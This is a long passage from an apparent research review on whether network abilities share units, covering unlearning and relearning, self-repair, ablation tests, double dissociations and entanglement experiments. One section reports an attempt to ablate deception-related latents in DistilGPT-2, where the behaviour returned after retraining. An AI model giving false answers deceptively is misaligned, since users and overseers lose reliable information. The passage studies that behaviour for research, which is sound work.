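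In their simplified model, a new task changes a feature's vector by

Δφᵢ = −η E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ]**w**,

where *f*ᵢ is how active the feature is, ŷ − y is the error on the new task and **w** is the direction the task reads. As in the earlier derivation, an activation multiplies an error. A feature that the new task never activates doesn't change, which is the best case for remembering. The worst case is a feature that both tasks use but that should count towards opposite answers. One exception concerns *weight decay*, a common training setting that gradually shrinks weights. It can make unused features fade together, so two features can degrade after the same training even though the new task used neither of them.

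#### What joint recovery can show

If retraining on some facts brings back others, the others weren't erased. But joint recovery doesn't show that the model stored the facts together. A retraining step on one fact lowers the loss on another if their gradients now overlap, and unlearning may have created this overlap. For example, if unlearning pushed the activations for both facts in the same direction, retraining on either fact will tend to reverse the push for both, even if the model stores them separately.

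The pattern of recovery can still narrow down the explanations. Suppose A and B both got worse, and a researcher retrains the model on half of A's facts.

| What returns | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rest of A, and B | One common change was hiding both |
| The rest of A only | Unlearning hid A, and either erased B or hid it in a different way |
| Nothing else | Unlearning damaged each fact separately, or retraining failed to reverse the common change |

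The researcher should also retrain on unrelated questions in the same format. If this restores A and B equally well, the model had probably lost the format or begun refusing to answer. A second control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned B. If that model's accuracy on B rises to 30 per cent through better guessing, only recovery above 30 per cent in the unlearned model is evidence that knowledge of B survived.

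Failure to recover is weaker evidence than recovery, because one method may fail to restore facts that another can, as the product experiment shows. Retraining may also damage B further, so it helps to measure B throughout retraining and not only at the end.

### One fact in several languages

Multilingual models are a good test of these ideas because researchers can ask for the same fact in several languages. Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, then made it unlearn facts about two of the 200 authors, using either the same language or another. They scored answers by whether they meant the same as the correct ones. Each column below is for a separate model, taught and questioned in the language at the top. The cells give the drop in its score out of 100, so negative numbers are improvements.

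| Language of unlearning | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 0 | 41 | 10 | 55 |
| Chinese | 7 | 77 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| German | 17 | −2 | 86 | 11 | 29 |
| Russian | 13 | −2 | 10 | 90 | 16 |
| Turkish | 16 | −6 | 8 | 3 | 95 |
| *Score before unlearning* | 93 | 82 | 90 | 95 | 99 |

The diagonal values are large, so unlearning worked in each language. The off-diagonal effects vary greatly. Unlearning in English cut the score for facts taught in Turkish by more than half but had no effect on facts taught in Chinese. The effects are also asymmetric, since unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by only 16 points, with a margin of error of 13.

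Before unlearning, the model taught in Turkish scored only 11 when questioned in English, so unlearning in English suppressed many facts that the model could already barely state in English. Either the two languages share knowledge that the model can't easily express in English, or training it to say "I don't know" in English made it more likely to do the same in Turkish. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model stores the Turkish and English versions of a fact together.

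Later tests favour the suppression explanation. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers, where the languages have the most in common, had changed little. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn the model's internal state into words, as one would expect of an output gate. They then computed the direction in which unlearning had moved the activations and moved them back along it, without retraining. This recovered about 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Google's Gemma2-9B. One direction can't contain the separate answers to dozens of questions, so those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. The languages therefore shared, at least in part, a way of suppressing answers.

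Lizzo and Heck intervened on the weights more directly. Their method, UNLEARN, first trains a small matrix for each layer on the target facts, which gives a set of directions in weight space, or *subspace*, associated with those facts. It then separates the directions that other tasks also use from those specific to the target, using the same projection that removes a direction from an activation vector. Finally, it subtracts the target-specific part from the model's weights.

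Lizzo and Heck applied this to versions of the facts in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and the Latin alphabet. When they removed the subspace common to all the languages, the model forgot the facts in every language but kept most of its general ability. When they removed the remainder for one language, the model forgot the facts mainly in that language, and its general ability in that language fell modestly.

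This is stronger evidence for a shared set of weight directions than the spread of forgetting from one language to another. Both removals are selective, and the general scores are evidence against a collapse. However, the researchers defined the first subspace by its overlap across languages and the second by the absence of overlap, so we should expect some difference between the two. Removing random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the directions they chose.

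The measure of forgetting also has limits. TOFU compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never learned the facts, and counts a *p*-value above 0.1 as success. That result means the test didn't detect a difference, not that the two models are the same. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, use their earlier results to show how much the verdict depends on the language of the question. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Its general score in that script also fell from 0.41 to 0.28, while its English score barely changed. So the model had become much worse at Hindi in general without reliably forgetting the facts.

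The apparent conflict with Xiang and colleagues, who found the shared layers mostly intact, may come from the difference in methods. Training a model to decline a question can leave its stored facts intact, whereas subtracting a subspace changes the weights that the researchers associated with those facts. But the subtraction could also have removed a shared way of retrieving the facts without removing the facts. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could retrain the model on half of the facts in one language, then ask for the other half in all the languages. Lizzo and Heck's October paper lists recovery by relearning among the tests future benchmarks should include.

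## When one ability survives: backup copies and repair

Two abilities can depend on the same unit without getting worse together. A retain set can hide the connection during unlearning. The connection also may not show up under ablation, because the network may hold a second copy of the unit, later layers may make up for the loss, or one ability may tolerate more damage than the other.

### Two copies of one unit

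Suppose a network carries the same signal in two neurons, *u*₁ and *u*₂, each with a strength of 1. Abilities A and B both depend on the larger value, max(*u*₁, *u*₂), and fail if that value is zero.

| Neurons removed | Signal that A and B read | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Works | Works |
| *u*₁ | 1 | Works | Works |
| *u*₂ | 1 | Works | Works |
| Both | 0 | Fails | Fails |

A and B share everything in this network, yet a researcher who removes one neuron at a time will record no drop in either ability.

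Backups can produce a double dissociation. Suppose A reads max(*s*, *p*) and B reads max(*s*, *q*), so both use neuron *s* and each has its own backup. Removing A's neurons, *s* and *p*, stops A but leaves B running on *q*, while removing B's neurons, *s* and *q*, stops B but leaves A running on *p*. Both lesions include *s*, so counting the neurons they have in common would reveal the sharing, which the ablation results don't show.

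### One unit, two thresholds

The same problem can arise without any backup. Suppose A and B both read the same neuron, which normally has a strength of 10. A needs a strength of at least 8, and B needs at least 4.

| Strength left after damage | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Works | Works |
| 6 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Fails | Fails |

The middle row looks like a single dissociation, although both abilities depend on the same neuron. The differences in margin described earlier can produce the same pattern in real networks. A larger dose reveals the shared dependence here, but a real experiment would also need the usual controls for general damage.

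### Facts stored more than once

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for duplicates in two multilingual language models. For a prompt such as "The capital of Tanzania is", they located the neurons that contributed most to the probability of the right answer. They suppressed these neurons one at a time, then suppressed pairs of neurons that had made little difference individually. Suppressing some of these pairs lowered the probability substantially. Similar pairs also appeared in models trained on a single language, so the duplicates aren't just one copy per language.

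Chen and colleagues point out that a neuron in such a pair may also store other facts. Removing it could then harm a second fact while the first survives on its other copy, so the two facts would not degrade together even though they share a neuron. The researchers tested only pairs because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Thirty neurons, for example, form 435 pairs but more than a billion subsets.

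A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), allowed groups of any size. It clustered neurons by the strength of the connections between them and kept the groups that could support the right answer on their own. The table shows the percentage drops in the probability of the right answer for GPT-2.

| Groups found for a fact | Drop with some groups suppressed | Drop with all groups suppressed |
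|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 61% |
| *Average reported* | *9.3%* | *55.6%* |

The results depend heavily on the choice of groups. With groups from *k*-means, a standard clustering method, suppressing some of them did nearly as much harm as suppressing all of them (34.4 against 38.9 per cent). In the same comparison, suppressing both neurons in the pairs found by the 2023 method lowered the probability by only 0.9 per cent.

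A small drop followed by a large one doesn't prove duplication, however. Suppose there are two possible answers, the right one leads by a margin *m* = 6, and two groups of neurons each contribute 3 to that margin. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−*m*), so it falls from 99.8 per cent to 95.3 with one group gone and to 50 with both gone, even though neither group is a copy of the other. Measuring the margin would distinguish this case from duplication, because here it falls from 6 to 3 to 0, whereas with true duplicates it would stay at 6 after the first removal and fall to 0 after the second.

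This alternative works only if the model was initially almost certain of the answer. At low starting probabilities, equal losses of margin cause roughly equal proportional drops in probability, so a sharp jump at the last group would be better evidence of duplication.

### Repair within a single run

*Self-repair* means that other parts of a network make up for a damaged part. It can happen in the same run as the damage, without any retraining. Researchers usually measure it with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. A component's *direct effect* is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right word. If nothing else changed, removing the component would lower the logit by that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

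self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right word's logit and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. In their example, an attention head contributes 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60 per cent of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the leading word's logit, and feed-forward layers that normally lowered that logit lowered it less. The model did this even though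 it was trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected teaches networks to compensate in this way.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average, and its extent varied greatly from word to word. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the right word's logit. An average of 70 per cent for one model therefore can't be used to correct the results of other experiments.

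#### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new divisor, *S*′, is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

If the logit is 15, the ablated head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can make up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this as a rough guide. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most.

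Repair can also come from the release of an opposing signal. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this accounts for self-repair more generally. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal in these neurons from λ = 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). Within that range, a later unit's contribution to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

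*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

If own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the unit contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule before and after the damage, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. A true emergency backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because the team had picked units that write words about truth and falsehood and tested the four models on only one task.

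*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that even when nothing is damaged, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. The reversal was absent early in training and grew stronger later. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which does repair itself, so this reversal can't be the only source of self-repair.

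Two abilities that share a unit can degrade by different amounts when the signals opposing that unit are stronger for one ability than for the other. Suppose the unit adds 2 to the right answer's margin for both A and B, and both answers lead by 1. For A, later neurons respond to the unit by subtracting 1.4, while for B nothing offsets it. Removing the unit also removes that subtraction, so A's lead falls by only 0.6, to 0.4. B's lead falls by the full 2, and B fails. A survives even though it depended on the same unit and had no second copy of it.

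#### Repair in small and large models

How much damage a network repairs can also depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of Mary-and-John sentences on which Li and Janson compared types of ablation. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, adjusting the damage so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of the heads' direct contribution. They then repeated the test with the outputs of selected backup heads, and of heads that normally suppress the leading name, held at their normal values.

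| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss in the final margin | Loss with both sets of heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the margin ended slightly above its original value, while the three larger ones lost between 54 and 68 per cent of the contribution removed. Much of this difference comes from the suppressing heads, which lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had far more suppression that could be lifted. The same shared heads could therefore seem irrelevant to an ability in a small model and essential to it in a large one. Gupta and colleagues tested only one kind of sentence, and other abilities might not follow this trend.

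The last column shows how much damage repair can hide. In Pythia-410M, ordinary ablation suggests that the retrieval heads don't matter, but holding the other heads fixed reveals a loss of 0.73. However, holding heads fixed also affects later layers. In the three largest models, the loss exceeded the contribution removed, so this method can overstate a unit's importance.

Recovery also depends on where the damage is. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped immediately after the altered layer and recovered by the final layer. In one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically did not recover when early layers were damaged. If A's units lie early in a network and B's lie late, one ability may lose more than the other partly because later layers repaired it less.

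### Ten rounds of removal and retraining

A network can also regain an ability through further training. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters. Deception here meant giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one. Kapelko trained SAEs on two of the model's feed-forward layers and scored each latent *f* by

score(*f*) = maximum activation on deceptive statements / (mean activation on true statements + ε).

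Each cycle suppressed up to 50 of the highest-scoring latents, with a limit on how far perplexity could rise. The model then trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, on deceptive statements alone. The deception score fell after each ablation but recovered during training, and it showed no lasting decline after ten cycles. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 36 per cent, from about 41.5 to 56.5.

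Kapelko takes this to mean that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with general language ability. On this view, the suppressed latents also served other useful functions, which the model then had to perform in less efficient ways.

**Cumulative damage from the procedure explains the rise in perplexity at least as well.** Most of the increase came during training, not at ablation. Fifty epochs on a narrow set of false statements could make a small model worse at predicting Wikipedia even with no latents suppressed. Kapelko mentions catastrophic forgetting as a partial explanation and acknowledges that the study lacks a control with random latents. A control with training but no ablation would be just as useful. If perplexity also rose to about 56 in that run, the increase would not be evidence about whether deception and language share latents. If perplexity rose much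 less when random latents were suppressed than when the chosen ones were, that would support Kapelko's reading.

The recovery is also ambiguous, because training on deceptive statements teaches the behaviour directly, so its return doesn't show that a backup survived the ablation. The score also measures how active latents are instead of counting false answers. It divides a maximum by a mean, so a latent that is usually quiet with occasional peaks will score highly even if it responds the same way to true and false statements. The latents were also unstable. When Kapelko blocked the same ones throughout an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity reached 120 after the first round of training, and Kapelko concluded that training had made the old SAE dictionary invalid.

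### How to look for hidden sharing

Removing units in pairs is the most direct test for a backup. If D(*i*) is the drop in an ability after removing unit *i*, and D(*i*, *j*) is the drop after removing both *i* and *j*, the interaction is

I(*i*, *j*) = D(*i*, *j*) − D(*i*) − D(*j*).

In the two-copy network, suppose that both scores fall from 90 to 10 when the signal disappears. Removing either copy alone changes neither score, but removing both lowers each score by 80 points, so the interaction is 80 for both A and B. The matching interactions suggest that both abilities rely on the same pair of copies. Researchers should calculate interactions from margins where possible, because accuracy and probability can show an interaction between units whose effects on the margin add up.

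Removing random subsets takes less compute than testing every pair. If each trial has an even chance of removing each copy, the score falls by 80 points in half of the trials that remove *u*₁ and in none of the trials that keep it. The regression on random subsets described earlier would therefore give each copy a coefficient of 40 for both abilities, although removing either copy alone does no harm. Adding a term for the product *x*₁*x*₂ would show that the damage occurs only when both are removed.

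Ahmad and colleagues' results illustrate why neurons in real models need to be tested in groups. Where two neurons carried the verdict, weakening both changed the later units more than weakening either alone. At low doses, weakening both caused a larger change than the two separate changes added together, because a neuron left intact still carried part of the signal.

Damaging a larger group again risks impairing the model in general, so the smallest group that harms both abilities is the most informative. Varying the strength of the damage within that group can then help show whether A and B depend on different units or on the same units but fail at different thresholds. If B begins to fail at somewhat stronger damage than A, while unrelated abilities still work, the two may well share the group.

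A single test at the end would show B as unharmed whether later layers compensated for the damage or retraining restored B. To distinguish these cases, researchers can read the network's provisional answer just after the damaged layer, test the final answer in the same run, and test again after any retraining. If B drops at the damaged layer but not in the final answer, later layers have compensated. If B drops in the final answer and returns only after retraining, the network has relearned it or regained access to it.

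## Testing the inference in networks whose structure is known

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew in advance whether the abilities shared anything. For instance, Orgad and colleagues had no independent knowledge of their models' structure to check their interpretation against. To measure how often the inference from co-degradation to sharing is wrong, researchers need systems whose structure they know independently, either because somebody designed it or because they can read it from the weights.

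### A microprocessor with one transistor missing

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this processor completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, then either changes a stored number or exchanges data with the rest of the machine. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors, disabled them one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

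Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games are programs that the processor reads from memory. A transistor can matter to only one game because that game uses an operation the other two don't. Someone who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

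Of the 1,945 transistors that mattered to any game, 80 per cent were needed for all three to run. The games do share hardware, as this co-degradation suggests. However, much of that hardware is needed to run any program, so the co-degradation is not evidence that the games have similar rules or graphics.

The simulation covered only the start of each game, so a transistor needed later in play would count as harmless. Removing transistors one at a time would also miss any that back each other up. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated one operation, such as the same sum at every step. For a language model, the equivalent is a target that isolates one operation, because a broad exam, like a whole game, needs many.

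A processor is an imperfect stand-in for a trained network because a small team designed it and it has little of the redundancy found in brains. Losing a single transistor stopped all three games from working 44 per cent of the time, while language models usually keep working after losing a single neuron. The proportions therefore won't carry over to language models, but the difficulty isn't limited to this chip. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic lesions to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules.

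### Double dissociation without modules

Trained networks can mislead researchers in the same way. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined the small network mentioned earlier, which he and Shallice had built to simulate reading disorders. As Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with small layers between these groups. A layer of "clean-up" units turned a roughly correct pattern of meaning into the exact one. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract.

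Removing connections from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. Patients show the same contrast. One patient could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete words, and another could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

Plaut's simulated network had no separate part for concrete or abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, and *Commentary on Thomas* explains that this lets them make better use of the clean-up connections and rely less on the path from the letters. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes the general case, in which two tasks both use modules M1 and M2, but one relies more on M1 and the other more on M2. Partial damage to each module can then produce a double dissociation between the tasks.

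Bullinaria replies that he and Plaut disagree only about the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute to the two kinds of word in different proportions, so damaging one set has the opposite effect from damaging the other. On this view, the dissociation did reveal real structure, a graded division of labour. In a language model, a double dissociation is evidence that two abilities depend on some parts to different degrees, but they could still share every part.

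Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test in a network with less room for specialisation. The network had one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the units for meaning. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10 to 80 per cent of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from letters usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the units for meaning almost always impaired performance on concrete words more. They interpret this as a division of labour and partial modularity.

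The mixed result for the connections from letters means that two copies with the same amount of damage in the same place could form a double dissociation. But the criterion was lenient, because Malharin and colleagues compared the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern for each kind of word and counted any difference in the right direction. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that such cases can be the tails of a bell curve. If random damage usually harms A slightly more than B, a few lesions out of a hundred will do the opposite by chance. Researchers who can damage a network thousands of times should therefore report the whole distribution of results, because the two most contrasting lesions will look like a double dissociation even when they differ only by chance.

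Such accidents are more likely in small networks. A unit adds up the contributions it receives, so if one neuron contributes 6 and the rest together contribute −4, removing that neuron changes the total from 2 to −4. Bullinaria found many contributions larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few in a network with 100 trained on the same task. As he enlarged such networks, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

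### Which patterns rule out a single process

The earlier proof that a single quantity can't produce a double dissociation applies to comparisons of each ability's score across two injuries. It doesn't apply when researchers compare the two abilities within each injury, as they sometimes do. In this invented example, both abilities depend on one unit.

| Damage to the unit | Score on A | Score on B |
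|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 | 70 |
| Severe | 20 | 40 |

A scores higher than B after mild damage, and B scores higher than A after severe damage. But both scores are lower after severe damage, so the reversal could occur because A and B decline at different rates. To exclude this explanation, A must score significantly higher after one injury than after the other, and B must show the opposite pattern.

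Even that comparison is valid only if both scores rise with the shared quantity, which may not be true of refusing and answering harmful requests. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, warned that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed looking for a *reversed association* instead. Finding one requires at least three conditions. Suppose three lesions result in the following scores.

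| Lesion | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 |

Between lesions 1 and 2, both scores fall. Between lesions 2 and 3, A rises while B falls. A single quantity can't produce both changes if each score always rises or always falls with it, because the two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner returned to the subject in 2003, in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, and Kadlec and van Rooij agreed in the same journal issue that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes. The two abilities could still share one or both of those processes.

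### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

None of these experiments tested whether more sharing leads to more collateral damage in a language model. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by controlling the amount of sharing during training. They trained six models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology, the forget set, made up about 3.7 per cent of the training text. Medicine, chemistry, and articles on the earth and environment formed an *adjacent* domain, and everything else was the retain set.

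To separate biology from the rest, the team used *Selective Gradient Masking*. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They then treated three portions of the text differently.

| Training text | Reserved part during reading | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other text | Off | All other weights |
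| The remaining 90% of other text | On | All weights |

Biology text can change only the reserved weights, and 10 per cent of the other text trains the model to handle other subjects without them. Some mixing is still possible because the remaining 90 per cent of the other text can change the reserved weights. To vary the degree of separation, the team used masking only for the last *p* per cent of training and trained each model normally before that, with *p* set to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100.

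#### Checking the separation

The team then checked that the procedure had worked. They took 1,024 test passages from each pair of domains, averaged the final layer's activations over each passage and scaled each average to length 1. This gave a cloud of points for each domain, and they compared the two clouds with three metrics.

The *Variance Entanglement Score* compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between them, so a lower score means less entanglement. *Maximum mean discrepancy* transforms the points by a function φ, chosen so that differences in the clouds' shape also affect their averages, and measures

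MMD² = ‖E[φ(**b**)] − E[φ(**r**)]‖²,

where **b** is a point from one cloud and **r** a point from the other. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both clouds onto 512 random directions. For each direction, it matches the projected points in order, from lowest to highest, and averages the squared gaps. Higher values of these last two metrics mean less entanglement.

All three metrics showed biology becoming more separate from the retain set as *p* increased. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models fell into two groups, and the experiment is closer to comparing two levels of entanglement than six. The retain and adjacent domains also drifted apart, though only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues had expected no change there, because masking treated both domains alike. They suspect that articles on subjects such as medicine contain unlabelled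 biology.

These metrics describe only the final layer's activations. If masking had added the same vector to those activations for every biology passage, the clouds would have separated even if the same neurons had processed all the text. The training procedure gives some reason to think that the weights separated too, but the metrics don't measure that.

#### What unlearning cost

The team applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first combined gradient ascent on biology with training on the retain set. The second trained on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third redirected the activations for biology text in a middle layer. The table compares the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

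| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set: most entangled model compared with the most separate ones | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Pushing weights away | About 1.3 times as much; error bars overlap | Same order; error bars overlap |
| Redirecting activations | About 4 times as much, with one irregular model | No clear order |

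The results on adjacent text under gradient ascent are the most persuasive, because no method trained on that text. Training did include the retain set, which can hide sharing. Pushing the weights away had a weak effect, possibly because that method's loss contains no biology text and so cannot directly target biology, however well the model separates it from other topics.

Wybitul and colleagues say that their results are direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. Their design supports this better than earlier work did, because only the model changed while the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. But they acknowledge that masking may have changed properties of the models besides entanglement. An obvious candidate is the concentration of biology knowledge, which masking steers into 1.6 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and 3 per cent of the attention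 heads. If that makes biology easier to disrupt, unlearning could reach the same level of forgetting with smaller changes to the weights, and would damage retained knowledge less for that reason alone. A first check would be to compare how far the weights moved in each model.

The error bars also leave out any chance differences between models trained with the same *p*, because the team repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds but trained only one model at each value of *p*. Such differences could explain the irregular result at *p* = 20. When the team redirected activations, that model lost about as little retained knowledge as the most separate models, although the metrics placed it in the more entangled group.

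Someone who saw only how little that model lost would have wrongly guessed that it kept biology separate. Differences between unlearning methods are an even bigger problem for inferring structure from damage. Redirecting activations did about 100 times less damage to the retain set than pushing the weights away, whereas entanglement changed the damage by at most a factor of four. A researcher can therefore learn little about which of two models is more entangled by comparing their collateral damage, unless the unlearning method was the same.

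### Erasing one clause of a logical formula

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough for researchers to read what they know from their weights. Each network learned whether a formula such as

(*x*₁ AND *x*₂ AND *x*₃ AND *x*₄) OR (*x*₅ AND *x*₆ AND *x*₇ AND *x*₈)

is true for a given set of inputs. Each bracket is a *clause*, which Kodama and colleagues treat as one concept. In these two-layer networks, some neurons have large positive weights on a clause's variables and detect that clause, while others suppress false alarms. The formulas had four to eight clauses. In some, every clause had its own variables, and in others the target clause shared variables with the rest.

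The team erased a target clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector, or by training a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the target (*distillation*). They tuned each method so that the network stopped recognising the target but still recognised the other clauses, so the experiment can't measure how often clauses degrade together. Instead, the team tested whether further training on only the other clauses would bring the target back. They counted the target as recovered if the network recognised at least 80 per cent of the target's cases within 60 steps.

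| How the clause was erased | Recovered, no shared variables | Recovered, shared variables | Median steps, no shared variables | Median steps, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% | 37 | 25 |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% | 14 | 6 |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% | – | 59 |

Sharing variables made recovery more common, but clauses without shared variables often recovered too. If half of all networks had shared variables, 36 per cent of the recoveries after gradient ascent would come from networks without them. After task-vector subtraction, 45 per cent would.

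Some of the advantage of shared variables may come from weaker erasure. Kodama and colleagues tuned their settings on a formula without shared variables and used them for every network. After erasure with the task vector, the weights of networks with shared variables stayed closer to their original values, and training directly on the target clause restored it in 5 steps instead of 10. The target was easier to recover in these networks whatever the training data. Gradient ascent is a fairer comparison, because training on the target took about as long in both kinds of network (6 and 7 steps). Recovery from training on the other clauses was still higher with shared variables, at 83 per cent compared with 46 per cent.

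Clauses with no variables in common can still share neurons. One neuron can detect several clauses, and the neurons that suppress false alarms can affect many. This could explain why a clause recovered when the network was trained on others with entirely different variables. Kodama and colleagues could have counted the shared neurons in these networks, but they don't report how recovery varied with that number.

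They propose that training on the other clauses reverses the original erasure. For each neuron and clause, let **d**₀ be the difference that erasure made to the weights and **d** the change during later training. They measured what share of **d** lay parallel to **d**₀:

parallel fraction = ‖**d**∥‖ / ‖**d**‖.

After task-vector erasure, the averages for training on other clauses were between 0.96 and 1.00, too high for random drift. But the measure gives the same value whether the weights move back towards the original or further away. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so erasure and later training may both tend to raise or lower all of the clause's weights together. The two changes would then be nearly parallel even if later training had no particular tendency to undo the erasure. Reporting the direction of the movement, and comparing it with changes in networks that never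 learned the target, would help show whether later training has that tendency.

### From damage back to sharing

Wybitul and colleagues asked whether sharing causes co-degradation. Most people who run a damage experiment instead see co-degradation and want to know whether sharing caused it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because even if sharing almost always causes co-degradation, most cases of co-degradation could have other causes.

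Davies argues that evidence from dissociations works by inference to the best explanation, and that we should ask only whether it shifts support between competing theories. The same standard suits co-degradation, and Bayes' theorem shows how large the shift should be. Let *s* be the probability, before the experiment, that two abilities share a unit. Let *d* be the proportion of sharing pairs that co-degrade, and *f* the proportion of non-sharing pairs that do. Then

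P(sharing, given co-degradation) = *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 pairs of abilities share a unit, so *s* = 0.3, and 80 per cent of these pairs co-degrade. Without controls, 40 per cent of the other pairs also co-degrade. Controls for general damage and for damage to separate units cut this figure to 10 per cent.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
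| Sharing pairs that co-degrade | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Non-sharing pairs that co-degrade | 280 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
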